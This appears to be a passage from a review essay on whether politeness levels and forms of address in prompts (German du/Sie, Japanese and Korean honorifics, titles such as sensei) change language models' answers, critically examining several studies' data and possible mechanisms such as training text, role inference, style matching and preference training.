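English has one form of the command "explain", but a German translator has to choose between the informal *erkläre* and the formal *erklären Sie*. Such choices are common. At least 29 of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to voice assistants, have two or more forms of "you".

It can also be unclear which form is neutral. Bitkom's *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024), a trade association survey, found that 99 percent of Germans who had used AI addressed it as *du*. *Sie* would be ordinary in a shop but unusual in a prompt to a chatbot.

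Finer politeness scales are even harder to match across languages. Korean speakers use two of their six speech levels, *hao* and *hage*, less and less, so *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which covers dialogues for a banking app, uses only the other four. An experiment that needed six levels in Korean would have to include some that sound dated.

Some polite phrases in one language have no counterpart in another. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* lists *osewa ni natte orimasu*, roughly "thank you for your continued support", as a stock phrase in Japanese business email. A literal English translation would be puzzling before a physics question. A translator may also change more than the polite forms. When Garcia and Firat made Google Translate use the formal "you" in a Spanish sentence, it also replaced the verb *sacaste* with the more formal *obtuvo*.

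Language models do not yet reliably judge whether a sentence has the intended politeness level. Jeong and colleagues found that models often confused the Korean levels *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. The models' agreement with human raters rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when software first checked the verb endings.

### Eight levels in English, Chinese and Japanese

Two members of Yin and colleagues' team, both proficient in English, Chinese and Japanese, wrote matching prompts at four levels of politeness in each language. Native speakers then helped expand each set to eight levels, and other native speakers ranked the prompts. If everyone had agreed on the order, the average ranks would have run from 8 for the politest prompt to 1 for the rudest. They ran from 7.74 to 1.18 in Japanese, 7.16 to 1.07 in Chinese and 6.80 to 2.00 in English. The English raters ranked levels 7 and 6 almost equally, at 5.97 and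 5.80. The English prompt with the insult "scum bag" averaged 2.00, which is the result we would expect if about one rater in seven had reversed the scale.

A ranking shows only the order within a language, so level 4 in English is not necessarily as polite as level 4 in Japanese. For example, the plain imperative "Answer the question down below" is at level 4 in English, while the Japanese imperative *kotaero* ("answer!") is so blunt that it is at level 2.

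The models summarised 500 news articles in each language and answered more than 5,000 exam questions. The English questions came from MMLU, the Chinese ones from a similar test called C-Eval, and the Japanese ones from a partial translation of MMLU with added subjects such as Japanese history. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested in all three languages, along with one other model in each. The exam scores in the table are not comparable between languages, because the tests differ and the Chinese marking tool scored only part of the set.

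| Language | Model | Best level | Score at best level | Lowest score, levels 2–8 | Score at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 60.02 | 57.14 | 51.93 |
| | GPT-4 | 4 | 79.09 | 73.86 | 76.47 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 7 | 55.26 | 49.02 | 28.44 |
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 23.41 | 20.85 | 19.57 |
| | GPT-4 | 4 | 30.60 | 29.73 | 29.90 |
| | ChatGLM3 | 6 | 21.54 | 19.35 | 20.67 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 51.98 | 49.70 | 44.80 |
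| | GPT-4 | 4 | 73.63 | 71.98 | 71.23 |
| | Swallow 70B | 6 | 39.30 | 37.40 | 33.30 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the best politeness level differs by language. This holds for GPT-3.5, which did best at level 8 in English, 5 in Chinese and 2 in Japanese. But GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did best at level 4 in all three. The remaining models each worked in only one language, so differences between them could come from either the model or the language.

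Even the best level is uncertain. GPT-4 scored highest at level 4, but its lead over the next-best level was 0.35 points in English, 0.19 in Chinese and 0.47 in Japanese, and chance can easily produce gaps of that size with 5,000 to 6,000 questions. GPT-4's clearest dip in English, at level 3, may have little to do with politeness. The exam prompt at that level included the instruction to "follow the order", which the exam prompts at other levels did not, and GPT-3.5 had its second-best English score at the same level.

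Abusive prompts had a more consistent effect. All three models scored lowest at level 1 in Japanese, and GPT-3.5 scored lowest at level 1 in every language. Llama 2's score fell from 51.28 at level 2 to 28.44 at level 1. Its base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, fell only from 54.09 to 51.19. The assistant version often refused to answer level-1 prompts in a separate test of social stereotypes, so refusals may explain much of the difference.

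The summaries scored about the same on quality at most politeness levels, but their length changed. GPT-4's English summaries shrank from 68 words at level 8 to 61 at level 1, and its Chinese summaries from 133 characters to 96. Its Japanese summaries fell from 155 characters to 133 at level 5, then rose to 146 at level 1. The ruder prompts set stricter length limits, which could explain the shortening in English and Chinese.

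### Five kinds of wording in English, Hindi and Spanish

Mehta and colleagues built PLUM, a set of 1,500 prompts with 100 in each of five categories in each of three languages. A language model drafted the prompts, and native or near-native speakers revised them. For the rude categories, reviewers checked that the wording was plausible in Hindi or Spanish and not just a translation of English rudeness. The topics include science but also economics, time management and writing emails.

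Five models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3) answered each of the 1,500 prompts three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite one and once after an impolite one. This produced 22,500 answers. The table averages the five models' quality scores from Mehta and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Example of the wording | English | Hindi | Spanish |
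|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | "Could you please help me understand…" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Negative politeness (deferential) | "I am sorry to bother you, but…" | 0.60 | **0.55** | 0.52 |
| Direct command | "Explain…" | **0.63** | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Positive impoliteness (blunt challenge) | "Seriously? You don't already know…" | 0.60 | 0.52 | **0.59** |
| Negative impoliteness (condescending) | "You probably do not even understand…" | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

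A different category of wording scored highest in each language, but an analysis of variance found a significant effect of wording only in Spanish (p = 0.001). In English (p = 0.21) and Hindi (p = 0.49), results varied too much between models for the averages to be very informative. In English, for example, GPT and DeepSeek scored highest with direct commands, Claude with positive politeness, Gemini with condescension and Llama with blunt challenges.

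In Mehta and colleagues' English results, the gap between a model's best and worst category was 13 percent for DeepSeek, 12 percent for both Llama and GPT, and 8 percent for Gemini. These figures don't support their claims that Llama is the most sensitive to tone and that GPT varied least.

### The effect of an earlier conversation

According to the abstract, polite prompts raise the quality of answers by up to 11 percent. The English results show no such gain from the wording of the question, and positive politeness has the lowest average of the five categories. The figure seems to come from the tone of the conversation before the question. In English, Llama averaged 0.639 after a polite conversation, 10.6 percent higher than its 0.578 after an impolite one. The same comparison gives 7.7 percent for DeepSeek, 6.8 for Gemini, 1.8 for Claude and 1.5 for GPT.

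| Earlier conversation | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.595 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| Polite | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.548 |
| Impolite | 0.594 | 0.527 | 0.545 |

The effect of the earlier conversation was significant only in English (p = 0.019), and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the nine effects tested across the three languages. In Hindi and Spanish, scores were slightly better after an impolite conversation than with no earlier conversation, which contradicts the claim that early rudeness lowers the quality of later answers.

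One of the score's eight parts, context retention, also tends to be higher after any earlier conversation, because it measures how closely an answer resembles the questions that came before. In English it averaged 0.52 with no earlier conversation, 0.61 after a polite one and 0.62 after an impolite one. Mehta and colleagues say that an impolite conversation mainly harms context retention and clarity, but their detailed tables show no harm to context retention in English.

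### What the quality score measures

All eight parts count equally in the quality score.

| Part | How software computes it |
|---|---|
| Coherence | average similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences |
| Clarity | share of sentences that a grammar classifier accepts |
| Depth | spread of topics, divided by the largest spread found |
| Responsiveness | probability that the answer fits the prompt, minus the probability that it contradicts it |
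| Context retention | similarity in meaning between the answer and the earlier questions |
| Non-toxicity | 1 minus the probability that the answer is offensive |
| Conciseness | number of distinct ideas divided by number of tokens |
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease, divided by 100 and kept between 0 and 1 |

Some of these tools were made for English. The Flesch formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

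and its constants fit English texts. A language whose words have 0.3 more syllables on average loses 25 points, or 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, even if its readers find the text just as easy. The grammar classifier learned from English sentences, and the toxicity detector from English comments.

The Hindi results look like the expected scoring errors. Averaged over all models and conditions, the grammar classifier accepted 75 percent of English sentences but only 50 percent of Hindi ones. Non-toxicity averaged 0.94 in English and 0.51 in Hindi, although most of the prompts asked for harmless explanations. The Flesch formula erred in the other direction, rating Hindi answers much easier to read (0.76) than English ones (0.52). The grammar and toxicity scores alone lower the Hindi average by about 0.086, slightly more than the entire gap between Hindi and English. The lower Hindi scores therefore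 do not show that the models give worse explanations in Hindi.

Comparisons within one language avoid this problem, but the way depth is measured creates another. The next table compares the leading category in each language with positive politeness, using the scores for the eight parts in the paper's appendix.

| Language | Leading category | Lead over positive politeness | Share of the lead due to depth |
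|---|---|---|---|
| English | direct command | 0.028 | 95% |
| Hindi | deferential request | 0.032 | 67% |
| Spanish | blunt challenge | 0.068 | 88% |

Wording had a significant effect only in Spanish, where depth averaged 0.56 for blunt challenges and 0.08 for positive politeness. The other seven parts together hardly differed. In English, depth also accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between answers that followed polite conversations and those that followed impolite ones.

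A real change in content is possible but not the likely explanation for this pattern, because the depth measure is too erratic. For GPT's Hindi answers to positively polite prompts, average depth rose from 0.000 with no earlier conversation to 0.967 after a polite one, while for deferential prompts it fell from 0.420 to 0.010. An average of zero over 100 answers would mean that practically none of them had any spread of topics.

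The figures also contain errors. In the appendix, all eight of Gemini's English scores for positive politeness after a polite conversation exactly match its scores for condescension with no conversation, probably because of a copying mistake. DeepSeek's Spanish average for blunt challenges is 0.643 in the main table, but the appendix figures average 0.558. By those figures, DeepSeek did best in Spanish with deferential requests, which contradicts the claim that all five models did best with blunt challenges.

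The score does not measure scientific accuracy, and its measure of depth poorly reflects how thoroughly an answer treats the physics. A derivation of momentum conservation from Newton's third law covers fewer topics than a list of remarks about rockets, billiards and Descartes, but it explains the physics more thoroughly.

### Do the results reflect culture?

Both studies explain their results by the manners of each language's speakers. Mehta and colleagues suggest that models have learned Spanish speakers' preference for assertive speech and Hindi speakers' preference for indirectness. Yin and colleagues compare some of the longer Japanese summaries to the way shop staff stay polite when a customer speaks casually.

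The data give these explanations little support. The Hindi effect is not significant, and the Spanish one depends almost entirely on the depth measure. English speakers usually soften requests, yet direct commands had the highest average score in English. The explanations also change to fit exceptions. When DeepSeek scored highest in Hindi with condescending prompts, Mehta and colleagues proposed that it treats assertive Hindi as a sign of clarity. If the account can explain high scores for both deference and condescension, no result could contradict it.

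Neither study rules out that models learned different patterns from their training text in each language. Yin and colleagues offer a more testable explanation for Swallow, a model specialised in Japanese, which did relatively well at politeness levels 6 and 3. They say the wording at these levels is common in Japanese exams. If this explains the results, the familiarity of the wording would matter more than how respectful it is.

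The language of a prompt can also change an answer when nobody varies the politeness. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. In one condition, the models received and answered the questions in one of 12 non-English languages, and software translated the answers into English. In the other, they answered in English in the role of a native speaker of that language. The translated advice was more concrete, more attentive to the people involved, and more helpful in explaining how to carry it out than the advice written in English.

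The questions were not about science, and translation may have caused some of the differences. Similarity to the English originals was highest for the Spanish translations (0.976) and lowest for the Japanese (0.876). Even so, the result is a reason to compare polite and blunt prompts within each language before comparing languages, because translation effects can otherwise mask the effect of tone.

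### Changing only the pronoun or the verb ending

The most direct test would keep a science question fixed and change only the grammatical forms that express respect. As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have done this with German *du* and *Sie*, French *tu* and *vous*, Spanish *tú* and *usted*, the Hindi pronouns or the Korean verb endings. Sato's experiment changed titles and kept the Japanese verb the same.

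The closest evidence comes from the middle of Yin and colleagues' Japanese scale. From level 6 to level 2, the request to answer the question changes almost only in verb form, and the instruction not to give reasons changes slightly.

| Level | Verb form ("answer") | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Swallow 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | *o-kotae kudasai*, respectful | 50.09 | 72.71 | 39.30 |
| 5 | *kotaete kudasai*, polite | 51.09 | 73.16 | 38.64 |
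| 4 | *kotaete*, casual | 50.52 | 73.63 | 37.40 |
| 3 | *kotaeyo*, written command | 50.75 | 72.70 | 38.45 |
| 2 | *kotaero*, blunt command | 51.98 | 73.13 | 38.62 |

No model's score rises or falls steadily with politeness, and the largest gap is 1.9 points. If the answers at two levels varied independently, the standard error of the difference in score would be just under 1 point, so a 1.9-point gap between the best and worst of five levels would not be unusual by chance.

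The Chinese prompts allow a similar comparison. Level 5 has no pronoun, and level 6 adds the respectful *nín* and changes "don't give reasons" to "no need to give reasons". From level 5 to level 6, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by less than 0.05 points, while ChatGLM3's rose by 0.89. These multiple-choice tests cover many school subjects, not just science.

A verb ending can change what a model predicts. In *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023) asked older Japanese and Korean models to fill the gap in sentences such as "___ said, 'I will study.'" They changed only the verb endings, such as from the casual *benkyō suru* to the polite *benkyō shimasu*. The probability of "she" relative to "he" was highest with polite but informal endings, and lower with rude and formal ones. The models had learned to associate verb endings with the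 speaker's gender, but the test does not show whether an ending would also affect which physics a model explains.

Other research examines the polite forms that models themselves produce. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a test of whether a model picks the right Japanese honorific verb for a situation, and *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) studies how models refer to people in Hindi and Bengali. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (2023) gave models the beginnings of formal and informal sentences and checked whether they continued with the same formality. The sentences came from different sources, including song lyrics, so their subject matter varied along with their formality.

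A German version of the missing experiment would need little more than the prompts *Erkläre mir den Impulserhaltungssatz* and *Erklären Sie mir den Impulserhaltungssatz*, each sent several hundred times. A model that matches the user's style will answer with *du* or *Sie*, and the readers scoring the answers could then tell which prompt it had received. Someone would have to remove those pronouns and the matching verb endings before the readers judged the physics.

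## Why a form of address could change an explanation

If an experiment found that a model's physics explanations differed in content between *Erklären Sie* and *Erkläre*, it would not show why. The model may associate a title or pronoun with the kind of text in which it usually occurs, infer from it who is speaking to whom, or match its style. The form of address may also trigger behavior the model learned from training on human ratings, or change the answer merely by adding words to the prompt. Several of these explanations could hold for the same model. They predict different results, but no published experiment seems to have separated them for forms of address.

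### Training text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose that on Japanese web pages, a question to a *sensei* is often followed by a derivation, while a question to a friend is often followed by an everyday example. Pretraining will then make a derivation more probable after *sensei*. The model can learn this from how often the word and the kind of answer occur together, without any representation of respect.

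If this account is right, the effect should depend on how people use a title in writing, not on the rank it conveys. The effect should already appear in a model that has only been pretrained, and it should be weak for titles that rarely occur near text about physics, such as *shishō*.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote longer English summaries at both ends of the politeness scale. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because polite language is common in instructional writing, which tends to be long, and insults are common in heated arguments, which can also be long. GPT-4 did not write more at the rude end, and they suppose that a better model can control the tendency to argue. They also link GPT-3.5's low Chinese exam score at the politest level (20.85, against 23.24 one level below) to the absence of polite phrases in Chinese exam papers. They made these guesses after seeing the results and did not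 examine the training text.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the kind of text a model is writing affects its content. The study had five models choose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, each with its own register and audience. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of the comparisons between two contexts, and changing the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the question. The effect was smaller for facts. The gap in average rank between richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 positions on questions such as life expectancy, and by 1.9 on matters of taste such as which country has "better vibes". In an explanation of momentum conservation, the choice of example is closer to a matter of taste than the law itself, so a form of address might affect the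 example more. However, a single honorific gives a model much less information about the expected text than an instruction to write a Reddit post.

Researchers could use an invented title to isolate the effect of the kind of answer that follows a title in training text. They could continue training two copies of an open model on the same physics explanations. Derivations would follow questions addressed to a "Toruma" in one copy's training text, and everyday examples would follow them in the other's. If the copies then answered new questions to a Toruma differently, the pairing of title and answer would be enough to produce an effect. To learn whether it explains the effect of *sensei*, researchers would have to count the kinds of answers that follow that word in the training text of a model that was trained on public data.

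### Role inference

A title also carries information about both people in the conversation. A model could combine it with the rest of the prompt into an internal representation of the situation, and then produce an answer that fits the situation. In simplified form,

P(answer | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(answer | r, question),

where r runs over possible pairs of roles, such as a professor with a student. A model need not calculate this sum explicitly, but the formula shows why the effect of a title may be modest. Suppose that 60 percent of professors' explanations contain a derivation and 20 percent of older pupils' do. If a title raises the probability of the professor from 50 to 70 percent, the share of answers with a derivation rises only from 40 to 48 percent. An experimenter would need about 600 answers per wording for an 80 percent chance of detecting that.

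Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes gave casual answers when addressed as *senpai* or *shishō*, which would be odd if a respectful title simply made a model more formal. But Japanese speech levels are often unequal. A younger student uses polite endings to a *senpai*, who may reply in plain ones, and a master may do the same with an apprentice. A model answering in the senior's voice would therefore be casual because the question was respectful. The invitations to learn together that Sato found also suit an older student, though less so a master.

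This explanation came after the result, and only one of the six models behaved this way. It also doesn't predict that Gemini would keep its polite endings when addressed as *sensei*, since teachers may also speak plainly to pupils. Training text could produce the same pattern without any roles, because *senpai* is common in school stories with casual dialogue.

Two prompts could help show whether the model responds to the roles or only to the word *senpai*. One would call the model *senpai*, and the other would say "As your *senpai*, I would like you to explain the conservation of momentum." If the model responds to roles, plain endings should be rarer with the second prompt, where the asker is the senior. If only the word matters, both prompts should have a similar effect.

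GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers when addressed as *senpai* or *shishō*, averaging 325 and 328 characters. Sato suggests this is because both words also evoke education. But with *sensei*, the everyday word for a teacher, answers averaged only 306 characters, hardly more than with the model's name alone.

The register of a prompt may also hint at the asker's age or knowledge. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) compared answers to users of different ages and levels of education. The greater the difference in age or education, the more the answers differed in the values they expressed. Among education levels, the largest difference was between users with a high school diploma and users with a doctorate. This happened both when a profile stated the trait and when only the earlier dialogue revealed it. Models can therefore adapt to unstated traits, but the finding may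 not extend to science explanations prompted by a form of address, because the study measured values and a dialogue reveals more about a user than a single title such as "Professor" does.

Asking a model what it has inferred about a user is unreliable. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), models often replied that they had no access to personal data, and OLMo and Gemma sometimes gave answers that reflected a user's age without mentioning it. Asking can also lead a model to make an inference it would not otherwise have made. *DAIQ* (2025) had models guess an asker's gender, race and socioeconomic status from questions that contained no such information, but this doesn't show that models make these guesses without being asked.

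Researchers therefore also use probes, simple classifiers that read a trait from the numbers inside a model. Probes trained on Llama-2-Chat-13B in 2024 identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, which seemed to show that the model builds a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task with a classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences of the conversations and used no language model at all. It did about as well:

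| Trait | Probe inside the model | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The users in these conversations were role-played and their messages revealed the traits, so the high scores don't establish that the model represents its user, although it may. A probe for forms of address would face the same problem, because it could recognise *sensei* just by detecting the word. Researchers would need to train the probe on some titles and test it on others, or on descriptions of the same relationship that contain no title.

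### Style matching

A model may also answer in the register of the prompt. In conversations and documents, one passage usually resembles the next in vocabulary and structure, so a model learns during pretraining to continue in the same style. This could indirectly change which physics the answer includes. An answer in plain words might say that nothing pushes the objects from outside and leave out the equation for the net force.

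The most detailed recent evidence concerns non-native English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at four levels of skill in each of five areas: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Misspellings and grammatical mistakes mostly did not carry over into the answers, but prompts with weaker organisation or a narrower vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses.

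Zhou and colleagues also found that one step up on the four-point skill scale was associated with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale, depending on the area. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rating about 0.21 points higher.

All the prompts were writing tasks, including requests to edit or translate a text. An edited text keeps much of the user's organisation and vocabulary, so part of the mirroring may come from the task. A single model also rated both the prompts and the answers, and its ratings of learners' essays correlated only moderately (0.47) with the writers' known proficiency. The study doesn't show that models mirror the style of a science question, or that such mirroring changes the scientific content of the answer.

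If models match the style of the prompt, they should answer casually when the title is casual and formally when it is respectful. But the models Sato tested stayed polite under *-chan*, and Gemini became casual under respectful titles, the opposite of what style matching predicts. Style matching better explains why nearly all the answers stayed polite, because every prompt used a polite verb.

To test whether style matching is the cause, an experimenter could combine each title with both a plain and an academic version of the question. If it is, the answers should follow the style of the whole prompt, and the title should matter little. The experimenter could also use prompts that specify the style of the answer, such as that of a school textbook. Any difference in the physics that disappeared under this instruction probably came from style.

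### Preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then have people or programs judge which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce answers that would score well. If these judges prefer fuller explanations when the question is worded formally, the model can learn to give fuller explanations in response to formal wording.

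Many methods of preference training aim for a model with

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the model before this stage, r the score that stands for people's preferences and β a number that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a full and a short explanation were equally likely, and the full one scores 0.7 points higher after "Professor" but no higher after the plain question. With β = 1, the full explanation becomes twice as likely as the short one after "Professor", a share of 67 percent, and stays at 50 percent otherwise. If the scores ignore the form of address, this stage multiplies the odds by the same factor for every title and so adds no new effect.

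The effect should therefore be larger in a tuned model than in its base version, which has only been pretrained. Yin and colleagues compared the tuned Llama 2 with its base version. Across politeness levels 2 to 8, English exam scores varied by 6.2 points in the tuned model and 2.5 in the base version. Chance alone would typically produce a range of about 1.8 points if the answers at each level varied independently. The much larger drop under abusive prompts also appeared mainly in the tuned model.

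Yin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and preference training together account for most of Llama 2's sensitivity to politeness. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the two, and they also had to reword the prompts so that the base version would answer. Their Japanese results suggest that abusive prompts can lower a model's score even without preference training. Swallow had no preference training based on human feedback, yet its score fell 5.3 points from politeness level 2 to the abusive level 1.

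Models seem to learn much of their skill with polite language before tuning. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had models choose feedback for someone's performance from phrases such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible". The base Llama 3.1 70B's choices correlated with people's choices at 0.66, and the tuned version's at 0.73. For the 8B models, the correlations were 0.11 for the base version and 0.17 for the tuned one, so size mattered far more than tuning. The test measured how models produce polite speech, not how they respond to it.

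Some developers publish a model after each stage of training, so researchers could ask every version the same questions about momentum. A base model may not follow requests, so researchers should put the question in a transcript where the answer comes next. To isolate the effect of preference training, they could train two copies of a model on the same ratings but remove every form of address from one copy's prompts. If only the copy trained with forms of address then responded to titles, the ratings would be the cause.

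### Sensitivity to any added words

A title might also change an answer only because it changes the prompt. When two continuations are almost equally probable, even a small change to the prompt can determine which one the model produces. If this is the reason, a meaningless addition should change answers about as much as a title does, and the direction of the change should be unrelated to respect.

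*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added one word to the end of 900 questions on elementary science, arithmetic and other school and university subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or toxic at one of three levels. The models had to answer with a single token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Highly toxic |
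|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

In six of the seven models, a random word did more harm than a swear word. In an experiment that compared only insults with plain questions, the whole loss would have seemed to come from rudeness.

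Random nouns are an imperfect control because, when a model may reply with only one token, "banana" at the end of a question can look like part of the question or a proposed answer. The effects were also smaller and mostly not significant when the models could answer freely, as they would when explaining momentum.

Sato's results contain a hint of the same sensitivity, since the length of GPT-3.5's answers depended on the spelling of *-kun*.

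A proper control would replace each title with a meaningless suffix that has the same number of tokens, such as "Gemini-motenu". A single suffix could have an accidental effect of its own, so the control needs several. With twenty, an experimenter could compare how much the averages vary among titles with how much they vary among nonsense suffixes. If they vary no more among titles, the titles' social meaning probably adds little.

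### Evidence from inside models

Zarra and Chiheb (2025), in *The influence of prompt politeness on response quality in large language models*, proposed that politeness acts through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it computes the next. The weight of token j is

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where the score sⱼ measures how relevant the token is at that point. According to Mehta and colleagues, Zarra and Chiheb treat polite words as a bias term in this calculation. They tested 150 pairs of polite and impolite prompts on DistilGPT2, and the polite ones drew text that was 14.1 percent more linguistically sophisticated.

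DistilGPT2 dates from 2019 and has only 82 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It continues text and has no special training in answering questions, so training text or style matching would also lead it to continue a more polished prompt with more polished text. Any added word, polite or not, also adds a term to the sum in the formula and takes some weight from the other words. To support a special role for politeness, the test would need to compare polite words with neutral words of the same length.

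Dobariya and Kumar suggest instead that tone routes a prompt into one of several reasoning modes. Neutral wording would trigger a fast mode with little reasoning, rude wording would trigger longer reasoning, and threats would trigger safety checks that use up effort. They call these modes speculative and hard to verify in closed commercial models. Their only direct evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40 percent between tones, but server load also affects response times.

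The account also draws on the routing in the Gemini 2.5 models, which sends each token through a subset of their parameters rather than choosing a reasoning mode for a whole prompt. When Kumar and Dobariya later switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning, the length of the visible answers still varied with the prefix, so such differences do not require a switch between hidden reasoning modes. A model with visible reasoning would allow a direct test. If tone works by changing the amount of reasoning, fixing that amount should remove tone's effect on accuracy.

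Shimgekar and colleagues studied three small open models, using an approximate copy of each that splits its internal activity into features people can more easily interpret. Some features responded specifically to the added word, such as one for "please" and one for "banana". Across the elementary science questions, the features they classed as sensitive to wording became 108 percent more active when the added word was polite, 155 percent when it was random and 163 percent when it was highly toxic.

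Large changes like this increase were to be expected, because Shimgekar and colleagues defined the sensitive features as those whose activity varied most between versions of the prompt. They also didn't switch the features off to see whether the right answers returned. The results therefore show that an added word changes activity inside the model, but not that this change causes the errors.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested such interventions for emotions rather than politeness. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then used the model's internal activity on these stories to calculate a direction, or vector, for each emotion. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model processed a description of an activity made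 it less likely to choose that activity, and adding "blissful" made it more likely. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

Two of their measurements bear on forms of address. In one, a user said that a marriage had been going "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The later stages of the model's computation still differed during the identical part, markedly so just before the answer began. The social or emotional content of a prompt's opening can therefore affect how the model processes an unchanged question that follows. In the other, the model's activity at the end of an emotional message was nearly unrelated to its activity just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The model seems to represent the user's emotion separately from the tone of its own answer. Role inference would likewise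 require it to represent the asker separately from the one asked.

Researchers could test for role inference by adapting the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, who did not study titles, politeness or science explanations. They could calculate a vector for speaking to a superior from stories that contain no titles, check whether *sensei* activates it, and then add it to the model's activations as it answers a plain question about momentum. If the explanation changed in the same way as it does after *sensei*, that would be strong evidence for role inference.

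### Why one title can have opposite effects

In Sato's experiment, *hakase* lengthened the answers of GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro but shortened those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. General sensitivity to added words explains this most easily, because it could shift different models in different directions. But it could also explain almost any other pattern, so this result is only weak evidence for it until someone runs the control with nonsense suffixes.

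Preference training could also explain why a form of address changes an answer, and why the change differs between models. Developers use different ratings and aim for different answer lengths, and even two models from one company can be tuned differently. One model may have learned to give a scholar more detail, while another may have learned to be brief with someone who sounds like an expert.

Training text alone is a weaker explanation for the differences between models. Large models learn from much of the same public writing, so if that writing often associates *hakase* with long explanations, the word should affect most models in the same way. Style matching is the weakest explanation, because Sato's prompts had the same style for every model.

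Role inference can explain both longer and shorter answers, since a professor might give a student a thorough lesson or a short, precise statement. But it then needs a separate assumption for each model about which of these a professor would give. An explicit instruction such as "You are a professor of physics" would test those assumptions. If the instruction lengthens the answers of the models that write more under *hakase* and shortens those of the models that write less, the title probably affects length through the role it suggests.

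## Tutoring, medicine and other uses

Two pupils ask the same tutoring program about momentum. One writes, "Professor, could you please explain why collisions conserve momentum?" The other writes, "why do collisions conserve momentum". The program gives only the first pupil the derivation from Newton's third law. It tells the second that total momentum stays the same and gives an example with billiard balls. Both answers are correct, but the derivation also shows that momentum is not conserved when a net outside force acts on the colliding objects.

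The pupils are imaginary, and with a real model a teacher could see the difference only across a whole class, not from one pair of answers. In Sato's data, Command R+ mentioned a derivation in 68 percent of answers when the prompt used *-kun* written as a character, and in 36 percent with no form of address. If one pupil used *-kun* and another used nothing, only the first pupil's answer would mention a derivation in about 44 percent of such pairs, only the second's would in about 12 percent, and both or neither would in the rest.

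### Depth by address or by request

Sato suggests that students could choose the level of explanation they need by using a formal title in the prompt for a more advanced one and a familiar form for a simpler one. This would suit beginners, who may not know the technical terms for what they want. A school could also choose a model by the kind of answer it tends to give, such as Command R+ for derivations and history or Gemini for intuitive explanations. Sato concedes that such flexibility is hard to combine with consistent teaching standards.

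The main objection to using forms of address to control how much physics an answer contains is that they also affect the answers of pupils who don't know this. Pupils' forms of address depend on their age, upbringing and first language, so some would get less physics without a teacher having decided that they needed less. It is also hard to guess which form will produce the most physics, since Command R+ gave the most derivations in response to the familiar *-kun*, and another model might respond differently.

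A pupil can control the answer more dependably by writing "Explain this for a first-year university student, with the derivation" than by using honorifics. The request is explicit, so the pupil can check whether the answer meets it. It also works in languages without honorifics, and it doesn't rely on an association between honorifics and answer content that may disappear when the company updates the model.

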